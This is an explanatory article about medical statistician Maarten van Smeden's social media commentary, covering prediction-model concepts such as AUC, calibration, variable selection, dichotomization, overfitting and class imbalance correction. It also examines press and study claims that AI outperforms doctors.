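# Maarten van Smeden's social media commentary on statistics and medical AI hype

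## Who is Maarten van Smeden and what does he post?

Maarten van Smeden is a medical statistician at UMC Utrecht, a university hospital in the Netherlands. He studies clinical prediction models, which are formulas or algorithms that use a patient's data to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a condition. As a methodologist, he also studies how to design, analyse and report medical research. He writes short posts on social media, first on Twitter (now X) and later on Bluesky, in which he reminds readers of statistical rules, jokes about academic life, announces papers, and pokes fun at the excitement around artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine.

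### Career

Van Smeden took two master's degrees at Utrecht University, in statistics and in epidemiology, and finished his PhD there in 2016. From 2017 to 2020 he was a senior researcher at Leiden University Medical Center, where he worked on ways to use routinely collected healthcare data, which doctors record for care rather than research. These dates come from Utrecht University's *Maarten van Smeden*, an older biography that still lists him as an assistant professor. The hospital profile, UMC Utrecht's *Maarten van Smeden*, lists papers from 2026 and gives his current post as associate professor of epidemiologic methods and head of the methodology research programme at the Julius Center for Health Sciences and Primary Care.

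He also directs a laboratory for AI methods with Olaf Cremer, a professor of intensive care. According to UMC Utrecht's *AI Methods Lab*, the lab's staff study questions ranging from statistics and study design to ethics and law, and advise the hospital's other AI labs. Although van Smeden jokes about AI, his job is to help people build it. UMC Utrecht lists *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* among his 2026 papers, with van Smeden as the last of seven authors. The title suggests that he does not oppose medical AI.

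### The accounts and what is left of them

Van Smeden wrote on Twitter as @MaartenvSmeden, the handle he printed on his lecture slides in 2022 and 2023. On Bluesky he is @maartenvsmeden.bsky.social, and his profile there lists his Utrecht positions and adds "views and opinions my own" (van Smeden, 2025). His earliest surviving Bluesky post, from 13 November 2024, reads "But let's not only focus on the bad things, good initiatives happen too". The opening "But" suggests that it probably follows another post, so he may well have joined earlier. He gives no reason for the move in any surviving post, and there is no dated follower count for either account.

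There is no comparable archive of his Twitter threads. Stored copies of his Bluesky profile cover about a year, ending in November 2025. Two of these copies together contain 37 of his own posts, but they have gaps. From 12 May to 11 August 2025, one copy has eleven of his posts, while the other, which reaches back to 2024, has only two of those eleven. If the second copy is as incomplete for the previous winter, most of what he wrote that winter is missing. We would therefore learn little from counting how often he returns to a subject.

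About a third of the entries in the fuller copy are reposts of other people's messages. One of them, a joke dated 31 May 2025 about a manuscript whose file name contains the word "FINAL" four times, could be mistaken for his. Another dismisses interpretable AI as a distraction, which is close enough to his 2026 paper on black box models that a careless reader could easily quote it as his own opinion. That repost is dated September 2024, but reposts keep the date of the original, so it doesn't show that he was on Bluesky that early. Some of his own posts no longer make sense because the stored text leaves out their context. "I made one for stats papers" (18 November 2024) presumably went with a picture, and "All the time" (6 December 2024) answered somebody's question.

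### The terms he takes for granted

Van Smeden writes mostly for people who already know what a prediction model is and how statisticians judge one. An invented example covers most of what a newcomer needs to know. Twenty patients visit their doctor with a painful leg. The doctor wants to know which of them have a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, and records whether each patient's calf is swollen and whether the patient has had a thrombosis before.

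| Swollen calf | Earlier thrombosis | Predicted risk | Patients | Patients with thrombosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 25% | 4 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 75% | 4 | 3 |

The predicted risks come from a logistic regression, the workhorse of the field. It works with odds, the probability p of the condition divided by the probability of not having it, so a risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The model adds up the patient's characteristics on the scale of the logarithm of the odds:

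log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.20 + 1.10 × (swollen calf) + 2.20 × (earlier thrombosis)

Each characteristic counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A patient with neither has log odds of −2.20, or odds of 1 to 9. A swollen calf adds 1.10 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by three, so a patient with only a swollen calf has odds of 1 to 3, a risk of 25%. An earlier thrombosis multiplies the odds by nine. Fitting the model means finding the three numbers that make the observed outcomes most probable, and for these twenty patients a computer would return the numbers above.

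Logistic regression uses odds to keep every prediction between 0 and 100%. A linear probability model adds up the risks directly, so with enough risk factors the sum can pass 100%. This explains van Smeden's (2025) joke on 23 July 2025 that, forced to choose between the two, he would take logistic regression "103% of the time".

A common measure of how well the formula works is the AUC, also written AUROC or C-index. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the condition than to one who does not. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Six patients in the table have a thrombosis and fourteen do not, which makes 84 pairs of one patient with a thrombosis and one without. The patient with the thrombosis has the higher risk in 60 pairs, the lower risk in 8, and an equal risk in 16, each of which counts as half. The AUC is (60 + 16/2) / 84, or 0.81.

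The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely the size of those risks matches the share of patients who turn out to have the condition. Here the match is perfect. Of the four patients with a predicted risk of 25%, one has a thrombosis, and the other rows match as well. But the formula came from these same patients, and a standard logistic regression always reproduces the total number of cases in the data used to fit it, so good overall agreement at this stage is close to automatic.

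This is why models need validation, which means measuring how a model performs, preferably in patients whose data were not used to build it. Suppose a second hospital also sees twenty such patients, with the same mix of swollen calves and earlier thromboses, but only three have a clot: one in the 50% row and two in the 75% row. The AUC is now 0.91, better than before. But the formula still predicts six cases, so its risks are on average twice as high as they should be. (With twenty patients this could easily be chance, and a real validation study needs far more.) The second hospital can now truthfully describe the model as validated. On 17 June 2025, when people on Bluesky were swapping facts that experts take for granted and outsiders find shocking, van Smeden posted "Validated does not mean it works as intended". It means that someone has evaluated the model, and they may have concluded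 that it does not work at all.

Two models that both do well on measures of predictive performance may give different predictions for the same patient. In a January 2026 paper listed by UMC Utrecht, Yusufujiang and colleagues, including van Smeden, studied AI prediction models for real cases of deep vein thrombosis. The paper's title reports similar predictive performance but "highly varying predictions for individuals".

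### The kinds of post

Some of van Smeden's posts are reminders, and he often labels them that way. On 8 October 2025, he wrote "Kind reminder" before warning that data-driven variable selection, which means letting the data decide which patient characteristics go into a model, makes things worse for most analytical goals. He didn't explain why or say which goals are exceptions, so readers who don't already know the argument must take his word for it or look it up.

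In a "periodic reminder" posted on 4 February 2025, van Smeden objects to dividing data analysis into statistics and machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data with less guidance from the analyst about their form. He writes that the two cultures share much of their history and many of their goals and methods, such as logistic regression, and he links to a journal article. The division clearly irritates him. Two months earlier, he had advised people who hear a confident account of how statistics, machine learning, AI and data science relate to each other to search Google, where they would find many equally confident but very different accounts. In July 2025, he joked about methods gurus who each think every analysis is "essentially" a problem from their own speciality.

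Van Smeden's favourite target in his jokes about academic life is the price of publishing. Under "gold open access", a journal makes an article free to read and usually charges the authors or their institution for it. On 23 November 2024 he proposed renaming it "Platinum Exclusive PDF on the internet". Half an hour later he complained seriously that academic publishing is a billion-dollar business that runs largely on public money. In January 2025 he conceded that publishing cannot be free but called "an annual $2.5 billion" excessive. The surviving text includes no source for that sum.

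Van Smeden's irony can be lost when a post is quoted out of context. On 19 May 2025 he wrote that universities should ban all use of AI from education because it will make students dumb, "and banning innovation has worked really well before". Without the last clause, he appears to demand the ban he is mocking. A week earlier he had been plainer about chatbots. He wrote that job applicants should use whatever technology helps them write the best letter they can, but that after dozens of letters with almost exactly the same opening paragraph he was getting "a bit tired of it".

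Van Smeden announces new work with "NEW PAPER" or "NEW PREPRINT" in capitals, a sentence on the subject, a link, and often credit to the colleague who led the study. Eight of the 37 surviving posts are announcements of this kind. On 16 December 2024 he announced a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, on 32 measures of how well prediction models perform. On 24 March 2025 he announced PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging a prediction model study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or analysis make the results misleading. He stressed that it covers models built with any technique, statistical or AI. He also uses these posts to criticise methods and models. On 27 January 2025 he wrote of "the harm" that a popular way of rebalancing data does to prediction models, and in March, marking five years since the start of a review of covid-19 models, he remarked that many of the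 models had been poor. Other notices are routine, such as a PhD vacancy in September 2025.

Van Smeden also argues with other people. The shortest of these arguments came on 19 August 2025, when he answered "No" to a piece of advice he quoted, which was point five of someone's series. It recommended judging a model that sorts patients into two groups by a precision-recall curve instead of an ROC curve. An ROC curve, whose area gives the AUC, shows the share of patients with the condition that the model flags and the share of those without it that the model flags, for every possible cut-off. A precision-recall curve replaces the second share with the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

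He can be more forthcoming, especially about his own papers. Within hours of announcing the preprint on 32 measures, van Smeden replied to someone about its treatment of the AUC. The other person's message has not survived. He pointed out that the paper describes the measure at length, notes that it is "just" semi-proper, and recommends proper measures for comparing models. He hoped that the other person would agree, and added a smiley.

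He leaves words like "semi-proper" unexplained, but the example of the twenty patients shows what this one means. A strictly proper measure gives its best average score only to the true risks. With a semi-proper measure, wrong risks can score just as well. Halving every risk in the table doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUC stays at 0.81, but the formula then predicts three cases of thrombosis instead of the actual six. With the halved risks, a doctor who sends everyone with a risk of 20% or more for a scan would no longer send the four patients in the second row, one of whom has a clot.

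## What do his posts on p-values, cut-offs and overfitting teach?

*A Very Short List of Common Pitfalls in Research Design* (2022) grew out of one of van Smeden's Twitter posts. In it, he lists mistakes that he regularly comes across as a medical statistician and admits he has sometimes caused himself. He gives most of them only a sentence or two and a reference, and leaves the arithmetic to the reader.

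### P-values and variable selection

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if a hypothesis and the analysis's other assumptions are true. The hypothesis is usually the "null hypothesis" that a treatment or a patient characteristic has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" if p is below 0.05. In *Tackling dichotomania (p<0.05) and other statistical diseases in pursuit of better science*, the biostatistician Carlin (2026) compares this with tossing a coin. If the null hypothesis is true, p = 0.05 is about as surprising as a fair coin landing heads between four and five times in a row. A p-value of 0.05 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true, because that chance also depends on how plausible the effect was to begin with.

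In his article, van Smeden complains that people easily forget that a non-significant result may be only weak evidence against an effect. Carlin gives a good example from a trial of the drug simvastatin, in which patients who took the drug averaged 12.6 days free of a ventilator, against 11.5 days with placebo. With p = 0.21, the researchers concluded that the drug "did not improve clinical outcomes". But the 95% confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from −0.6 to 2.8 days. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a benefit of 2.6 days, which this interval doesn't rule out.

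One defence of a fixed cut-off comes from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the theory of hypothesis testing in the 1930s and wanted rules of behaviour that would seldom lead people wrong in the long run. A regulator who has to approve or reject one drug after another can use such a rule if it is set before the data come in. Carlin doubts that many trials lead directly to a decision, or that significance alone often settles one. Giving up on significance also has a risk, which van Smeden calls "point-estimate-is-the-effect-ism", the habit of treating the single best estimate as if it had no uncertainty.

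Van Smeden's reminder of 8 October 2025 named three ways of using the data to choose predictors. In univariable screening, the researcher tests each candidate on its own and keeps the significant ones. In forward selection, the researcher starts with an empty model and keeps adding whichever predictor improves it most. Stepwise selection also lets the researcher remove predictors that no longer seem to help. Suppose someone screens 20 characteristics that have nothing to do with the disease. Each has a 5% chance of passing a 0.05 cut-off, so if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

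The cut-off can also exclude useful predictors or exaggerate their coefficients. If a predictor's true coefficient is twice its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate), it will miss the cut-off in 48% of samples. In the rest, it passes partly by luck, and its estimated coefficient is on average 39% too large. Standard software then calculates p-values and confidence intervals as if the researcher had chosen the model in advance, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

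Van Smeden makes fun of the habit of dropping variables that are not statistically significant in two undated posts. In medicine, he writes, you of course want all "important" risk factors in your model all the time, unless one is not statistically significant, in which case you can drop it "without issues". In the article, he warns that removing such variables may not make the results easier to interpret and may increase overfitting.

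In what looks like a follow-up to the October reminder, van Smeden makes an exception for the lasso, a method that shrinks all the coefficients towards zero and drops the predictors whose coefficients reach zero. He writes that it can be "an excellent choice" for someone who wants only good predictions and has a rather large sample. This makes sense, because the shrinkage counteracts the exaggeration and a large sample makes the choice of predictors more stable. But the lasso would be a poor way to test whether a drug prevents strokes. The researcher would need to adjust for any characteristic that affects both who gets the drug and who has a stroke, and the lasso may drop one because it adds little to the predictions.

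### Dichotomization

In the article, van Smeden describes a "natural tendency" among researchers to split measurements into two groups, such as young and old, as soon as they have collected the data. He borrows the statistician Stephen Senn's word for this, "dichotomania", and calls the practice "very often a bad idea".

If blood pressure follows a normal distribution and a researcher splits the patients at the median into "high" and "low", the correlation between the original measurement and the two-group version is √(2/π), or about 0.80. If the outcome changes in a straight line with blood pressure, the split shrinks the correlation with the outcome by the same factor. The strength of the evidence for a weak correlation depends on the number of patients times the square of the correlation, and the square of 0.80 is 0.64. So splitting 100 patients at the median leaves about as much information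 as the original measurements from 64 patients. An uneven split loses more, and comparing the highest tenth with everyone else leaves the information of about 34 patients.

Cutting up outcomes is wasteful in the same way. In *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, Erik van Zwet (2026) describes a study of 21,435 randomised trials he did with Senn and Frank Harrell. Two thirds had a binary outcome, meaning one with only two values. These trials had more patients on average than those with a numerical outcome, but also larger standard errors and fewer significant results. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dichotomization, since some outcomes, such as death, have only two values to begin with. But according to van Zwet and his co-authors, in many trials researchers lost information unnecessarily by turning a number into "responders" and "non-responders".

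A cut-off should come at the end, when the model has already used the full measurements to predict a risk. People usually defend earlier cut-offs by saying that doctors have to decide whether to treat. Someone replying to van Zwet's post pointed out that a track coach also has to decide whether to select a runner, but doesn't use a stopwatch that shows only "fast" and "slow". A doctor who scans everyone with a thrombosis risk of 20% or more accepts four fruitless scans for every clot found among patients right at the cut-off. A cut-off for a single measurement can't represent that trade-off, because the patient's risk also depends on everything else the doctor knows.

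Another commenter described what happens when a cut-off is applied too early. Doctors diagnose acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, partly from the blood level of the enzyme lipase, with a cut-off of 300 units. Taken together, results above the cut-off multiply the odds of pancreatitis by about nine, which would raise a patient's risk from 10% to 50%. But those results include levels of 3,000. The commenter reckons that a level of 301 should hardly change the odds, so a patient with that result would still have a risk of about 10%.

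Streiner's *Breaking up is Hard to Do* allows dichotomizing a measurement only if it has a highly skewed distribution or a nonlinear relation with another variable. Neither exception is very convincing, because taking logarithms often deals with skewness, and van Smeden's article refers readers to splines, which are flexible curves for nonlinear relations.

A better exception came up in the discussion with van Zwet. Suppose a treatment leaves the average of some measurement at 0 but raises its standard deviation from 1 to 2. The share of patients below −0.5 rises from 31% to 40%, but a comparison of averages would not show this. If patients become ill below −0.5, we want to know that share. Van Zwet agreed that it depends on the context. He also thought it can make sense to analyse how many patients have no seizures separately from how many seizures the others have, because different processes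 may be involved.

Researchers who want groups can at least use more than two. Altman and Royston (2006) note in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that with four or five groups the loss of information can be quite small. But they say researchers should never search the data for the cut-off with the most impressive result. Like screening predictors, this search exaggerates the difference and makes the confidence interval too narrow.

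### Overfitting

On his lecture slides, van Smeden divides the expected error of a prediction model into three parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

The irreducible error is chance variation in the outcome that no model can predict. The other two parts describe what would happen if researchers developed the same model many times, each time in a new sample of patients. Bias is how far off the predictions would be on average, for example because the model fits a straight line to a curved relationship. Variance is how much the predictions would differ from one sample to the next. An overfitted model has too much variance because it has picked up chance patterns, which differ between samples.

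A linear regression of the right form has no bias, but with 20 parameters and only 50 patients it still overfits. Fitting the model absorbs 20/50 of the chance variation in the outcomes, so the expected squared error in these patients is (1 − 20/50)σ², or 0.6σ², where σ² is the irreducible error. No model can have an expected error below σ² when it predicts outcomes it hasn't seen. If the same 50 patients had new outcomes, the expected error would be (1 + 20/50)σ², or 1.4σ², which is more than twice as large. Chance variation in the new outcomes contributes σ² of this, and the old noise that is now in the coefficients contributes 0.4σ². For entirely new patients, the expected error would be higher still, about 1.7σ² if the predictors are normally distributed.

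With only five parameters, the variance for the same 50 patients falls from 0.4σ² to 0.1σ². The smaller model predicts better as long as leaving out the other 15 adds less than 0.3σ² of squared bias. The variance falls this much only if the researcher picks the five without looking at the outcomes. Searching the data for the best five brings much of the variance back, which is one reason van Smeden dislikes data-driven selection.

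Another remedy is to include more patients. In his article, van Smeden recommends calculating the minimum sample size for the purpose at hand and being sceptical about rules of thumb. A well-known rule requires ten patients with the outcome for every predictor, and he was the first author of a 2016 paper whose title states that there is "no rationale" for it. A fixed ratio ignores how much the predictors explain. In the linear regression, the variance is 0.4σ² whatever the predictors are. This does little harm if they explain most of the differences between patients, but if they explain almost nothing, the model does worse than predicting the average for everyone.

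Van Smeden also has a slide on double descent, in which a model's error on new patients may first fall, then rise, and then fall again as the model gets larger. With 50 patients and unrelated, normally distributed predictors, the variance for new patients is about 0.7σ² with 20 predictors, 11σ² with 45, and only 0.1σ² with 500. When there are nearly as many predictors as patients, the model can fit the data almost exactly, but often only with huge coefficients. With 500 predictors there are infinitely many exact fits, and the 0.1σ² is for the one with the smallest coefficients. That fit spreads the noise thinly across the predictors, but it does the same to the real signal, so the bias may be large. The formula on van Smeden's slide still holds, but the number of parameters is no longer a good guide to the variance.

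Very large neural networks have benefited from this exception to the simple trade-off. But Cook (2026), in *From logistic regression to AI*, observes that neural networks often don't work well at all with little data, and that classical statistics gave good reason to expect diminishing returns from more data. A hospital with a few hundred patients shouldn't count on double descent to make an oversized model work.

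### Class imbalance correction

If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is right 99% of the time but useless. To avoid this, many developers balance the data first, so that patients with and without the disease are equally common. Random undersampling discards patients without the disease, random oversampling duplicates patients with it, and SMOTE creates artificial patients by blending the characteristics of similar real ones. On 27 January 2025, van Smeden was "really glad" to see a paper in print about the harm that balancing does.

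The odds of the disease are 1 to 99 in the original data and 1 to 1 in the balanced data. Balancing has multiplied the odds by 99, and a model trained on the balanced data will inflate each patient's odds by roughly the same factor. A patient with a true risk of 5% has odds of 1 to 19. Multiplied by 99, these become 99 to 19, which is a predicted risk of about 84%.

The order of the patients stays the same, so in this idealised case the AUC does too. A developer who then flags everyone with a reported risk above 50% is flagging everyone with a true risk above 1%. They could get the same result by leaving the data alone and moving the cut-off to 1%. In simulations with logistic regression, Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues had already found that such corrections made the predicted risks far too high without improving the AUC (*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction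 models*, 2022).

The newer paper, *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024; published in Statistics in Medicine in 2025), extends the question to machine learning. The team simulated 2,000 datasets for each of 18 scenarios. The scenarios varied in how many patients had the outcome (50%, 20% or 2%), the number of predictors (8 or 16) and the sample size (half, equal to or double the recommended minimum). In every scenario the team compared 30 models, combining six algorithms with four corrections and no correction. Two of the algorithms, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, have balancing built in. The others were logistic regression, support vector machines (which look for a boundary between the two groups), and random forests and XGBoost (which combine many decision trees).

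When 20% of patients had the outcome, the four ordinary algorithms were well calibrated without correction. With correction, every combination except a random forest with oversampling overestimated the risks. For RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble without further correction, the median calibration intercept was about −1.3, where 0 is ideal and negative values mean that the risks are too high. This is close to the expected value, since balancing a 20% outcome multiplies the odds by four and −log 4 is about −1.4.

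At 2%, no model was reliably well calibrated. The uncorrected models varied a lot between datasets, but only the four ordinary algorithms without correction got the average risk about right. For logistic regression, correction raised the median Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, from 0.02 to between 0.15 and 0.19. (Giving everyone a risk of zero would also achieve a score of 0.02.) Carriero and colleagues then recalibrated the models by adjusting the predicted risks to fit the observed outcomes, but the corrected models were still rarely better calibrated than the uncorrected ones.

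Simulated patients are tidier than real ones, and van Smeden is an author of both studies. But a separate, Danish-led group got similar results with ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on the original data with models trained on balanced data. Balancing lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and worsened the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080.

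The best case for correction is that sometimes only the ranking of patients matters. A clinic that has time to call its 50 highest-risk patients doesn't need to know whether their risks are 5% or 84%. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations with a 2% outcome, all four corrections improved the AUC of support vector machines and random forests but worsened it for XGBoost. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model*, a 2026 paper on deaths after heart surgery, cites Yang and colleagues, who combined several resampling methods and reported better detection of rare deaths and better results outside the original data. It also cites studies that found the familiar overestimation of risk.

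A developer who has already balanced the data can undo much of the damage by dividing the predicted odds by 99. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, a 2024 paper with van Smeden as last author, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues tested a correction for this distortion and generally got better calibration with the same AUC. But the correction can't bring back the patients discarded by undersampling, which keeps only 200 of 10,000 patients if 1% have the outcome. Balancing seems reasonable to try if ranking is the only goal, as long as the developer also tries the original data. Carriero and colleagues conclude that correcting class imbalance is "not always necessary and may even be harmful", which is more cautious than van Smeden's announcement of "the harm".

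## How does he judge claims that AI outperforms doctors?

In his 2023 talk *Rage Against the Machine Learning*, van Smeden shows how a small difference between prediction models became news that a computer had beaten doctors. He puts up the conclusion of a scientific paper, then its results, then the press coverage, and finally the word "HYPE!".

### The heart disease paper and its headlines

In *Machine learning models in electronic health records can outperform conventional survival models* (2018), Steele, Denaxas and colleagues used medical records to predict deaths among 82,197 people in England with coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. During follow-up, 23% of the patients died. The researchers built their models on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest.

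Their benchmark was a Cox regression, a standard way to predict how long people will survive. It starts from a death rate that all patients share and multiplies it by a factor for each characteristic. Experts had chosen 27 characteristics for it, such as age, smoking and diabetes, while the machine learning models could use 586 items from the records. One of these models was a random forest. Another, the elastic net, is also a Cox regression, but with shrinkage much like the lasso's.

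The C-index here is the chance that a model correctly picks which of two patients will die first.

| Model | Predictors used | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Age alone | 1 | 0.74 |
| Cox regression with the experts' choice | 27 | 0.793 |
| Random forest | 98 | 0.797 |
| Elastic net | 270 | 0.801 |

Out of 1,000 pairs of patients, the elastic net would put about 801 in the right order and the experts' model 793. Assuming the older patient would die first would get about 740 right. The elastic net's eight extra pairs may be due more to the longer list of predictors than to machine learning. An ordinary Cox regression with 155 predictors from that list had a comparable C-index, and random forests with only the experts' 27 predictors did about as well as the best Cox models.

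Steele and colleagues had a better argument than those eight pairs. Their data-driven models needed no experts to pick the predictors and no imputation, the laborious filling in of missing values. Imputation may also have made the experts' model look more accurate than it was. The researchers imputed values for all patients together and used some measurements from after the prediction date, so information about the test patients may have leaked into the model.

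The experts in this study only chose characteristics for a formula, and no doctor predicted anything. But ITPro reported, in *An AI is better at diagnosing heart disease than a doctor*, that the AI had been more accurate than "trained doctors". The headline is also wrong about the task, because every patient already had a diagnosis and the models predicted death from any cause.

Business Recorder ran a similar headline, *Artificial Intelligence outshines doctors at predicting heart disease deaths*, although the article soon explains that the comparison was with models designed by medical experts. Digital Trends' headline was *A.I. bests experts at predicting deaths from heart disease*, but in the article Andrew Steele himself says only that, without telling the computer which variables mattered, "we did just as well".

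Van Smeden's "HYPE!" is a fair verdict on these headlines but too harsh for the paper. Its title says only that machine learning "can outperform conventional survival models", which is true, though readers have to check the results to see how small the improvement is. But researchers themselves often exaggerated at the time. Vanian (2020), in *Is A.I. better at diagnosing illnesses than doctors?*, reported on a BMJ review that found many studies of AI and medical images had overstated their conclusions.

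### Small gains and complicated models

Van Smeden doesn't mention the heart disease paper in any of his surviving posts, but some of his general points from 2025 fit it well, including that a slightly higher AUC does not make a model good. The random forest had a higher C-index than the experts' model but much worse calibration. Steele and colleagues plotted the observed death rate against the predicted five-year risk and measured the area between that curve and the line of perfect agreement. The area was 0.086 larger for the random forest, so across the range of risks, its predictions were on average roughly nine percentage points further from the observed death rate than those of the experts' model.

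The elastic net did better, with an area of 0.075. (The paper presents this figure as a score on which 1 is perfect, but also describes the model as well calibrated, so it is presumably the area.) Age alone did better still, with an area of 0.065. This counts less against the elastic net than it might seem to, because a model that gives everyone the average risk is also perfectly calibrated. But anyone defending the elastic net has to rely on those eight pairs.

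Van Smeden says needless complexity deserves "Occam's taser", an upgrade of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two equally good explanations. The elastic net, with its 270 predictors, looks needlessly complex. Some predictors, such as home visits and laxative prescriptions, are probably signs of frailty. Steele and colleagues warn that how much home visits contribute will depend on the criteria for making them and how staff record them, so the model may do worse in another country.

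But the experts' model also takes work to use. The records lacked a cholesterol measurement for 64% of patients and a heart rate for 92%, and somebody has to measure or estimate the missing values to use the version with a C-index of 0.793. If a computer can read the complicated model's 270 items straight from the records, that model may be less work.

Right after "HYPE!", van Smeden shows a 2019 review by Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, which compared machine learning with logistic regression for clinical prediction models. The review is a good answer to anyone who thought in 2019 that machine learning always predicts better, but it doesn't cover later methods.

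It also fits poorly with van Smeden's own views. In a 2023 article with Samuel Finlayson and Andrew Beam, he argued that machine learning and statistics are not separate fields, and he made the same point in a "periodic reminder" in February 2025. The heart disease paper supports him. Its best model was a penalized Cox regression, so statisticians and machine learning researchers could both claim its score of 0.801. The result of any comparison between the two fields depends partly on how the person making it classifies such methods.

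### Comparisons with real doctors

Van Smeden credits machine learning with useful methods for medical images. One imaging example in his talk, the CAMELYON16 competition, compared algorithms with doctors. Teams built algorithms to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using microscope slides from two Dutch hospitals, one of them UMC Utrecht. Van Smeden notes that 390 teams signed up, 23 submitted an algorithm, and the AUCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.99.

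These numbers are correct, but we can learn little from the drop from 390 to 23, since signing up for a competition is easy. The range of AUCs is more interesting, because someone who reads that "AI" can find cancer in lymph nodes doesn't know whether to expect the best of these algorithms or the worst, which was hardly better than guessing.

The best algorithm had an AUC of 0.994 on 129 test slides. Eleven pathologists who examined the same slides averaged 0.81, but they had only about two hours, less than a minute per slide. Another pathologist, who took 30 hours, reached 0.966, about the same as the average of the top five algorithms.

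No hospital can spare 30 hours for this, so the hurried panel was the more realistic comparison in terms of time. But the panel had to work without a special stain that shows up cancer cells, which Dutch pathologists have to use when a slide looks clear. The panel caught 93% of the slides with larger tumour deposits but only 38% of those with just small ones. The organisers had deliberately included more of these difficult slides than a pathologist would normally see. So the best algorithm outperformed doctors at reading single slides quickly and without the stain.

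Van Smeden is wrong about another imaging study when he says on his slide that its accuracy was estimated from training data, which would make overfitting a serious worry. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to recognise diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina in people with diabetes, in photographs of the eye. They developed the network with 128,175 images from the United States and India and tested it on two separate sets, one of 9,963 images from American screening sites and one of 1,748 images from three French hospitals. The AUCs were 0.991 and 0.990.

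The researchers did use the development data to choose two cut-offs for calling an image positive, which may be what confused him. It is fine to choose a cut-off in one dataset and test it in another.

Other objections to the study are stronger. The correct answer for each image was the majority verdict of seven or eight ophthalmologists, so if most of them missed something, the network could not be scored as correct for detecting it. The two AUCs also exclude photographs too poor to grade. When the network also had to flag those, its AUC in the American set was 0.974.

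People running a screening programme also need to know how many alarms will be false. In the American set, 7.8% of the gradable images showed disease serious enough for a referral. Given 1,000 such images, the network at its more sensitive cut-off would correctly refer about 76, raise about 61 false alarms and miss two cases. That may well be acceptable for a disease that can cause blindness. But Gulshan and colleagues had not tried the network in a clinic, so van Smeden's warning that "validated" does not mean a model works as intended still applies.

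By contrast, he is too generous to a trial of tuberculosis screening. In *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough*, MacPherson, Webb and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,462 adults at a clinic in Malawi to usual care, HIV testing, or HIV testing plus a chest X-ray that software checked for signs of tuberculosis. Van Smeden shows the median time to tuberculosis treatment, which was 11 days with usual care and 1 day with the X-ray.

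Only 5 patients in the first group and 15 in the second started treatment, and the medians describe just those patients. Since the screening affected who got treatment, comparing the medians no longer compares two random groups. The hazard ratio is a fairer measure because it takes account of everyone in both groups. It was 2.86, so people in the X-ray group started treatment at nearly three times the rate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.04 to 7.87.

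The result also can't be credited to the software alone. Of the patients who had the X-ray, 68% scored high enough to qualify for a rapid sputum test at the clinic, and this test confirmed the disease. No group got the same prompt sputum test without the software. The whole package cost about $20 more per person than usual care, and the researchers estimated a 0% chance that it was cost-effective, even at a threshold of $1,200 per year of healthy life gained. They followed patients for only 56 days, however, so they may have missed later benefits. Still, MacPherson and colleagues measured what happened to patients, unlike the other studies in these examples.

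### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Van Smeden's surviving posts end in November 2025, so they don't show what he thinks of later studies. His objections are easy to apply to those studies, as is the advice for authors, editors and peer reviewers in *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* (2024). In that paper, Drogt and colleagues complain that such claims often lack specificity, context and empirical support. A claim that AI outperforms doctors means very little unless it specifies which doctors, what task and what information was available.

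In April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues published a study in Science that included 76 real patients from an American emergency department. OpenAI's model o1 found the correct diagnosis in 67% of cases using written information from triage, when staff first assess a patient. Two senior doctors found it in 55% and 50% of cases. Because doctors did take part, the study avoids the worst fault of the heart disease headlines.

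The press release claimed that the model had "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro calls this too optimistic because the task was to give a second opinion from text, not to make real-time decisions about patients.

The study was also small, with two doctors and 76 patients. If we treat the results as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between 67% and 55% runs from about −3 to 27 percentage points, though comparing the answers patient by patient might narrow it. Wei Xing, another of the experts, points out that the study didn't analyze which patients the model fails on. They might be mostly elderly, for example.

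Xing also worries about an experiment on managing patients, in which doctors using the model GPT-4 scored 41%, GPT-4 alone 42%, and doctors without AI 34%. He suggests that the doctors may have deferred to the AI instead of thinking for themselves. Or they may have recognised good advice, and we can't tell which from these averages.

One weakness of the study is that better models than o1 were available by the time it appeared, which probably works against AI. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and Aldo Faisal remarks in the same collection that each generation of leading models has outperformed the last.

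Microsoft had already reported a much wider gap in 2025, when it announced that its diagnostic system had solved 85.5% of 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, against 20% for 21 experienced doctors (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, *AI vs doctors*, 2025).

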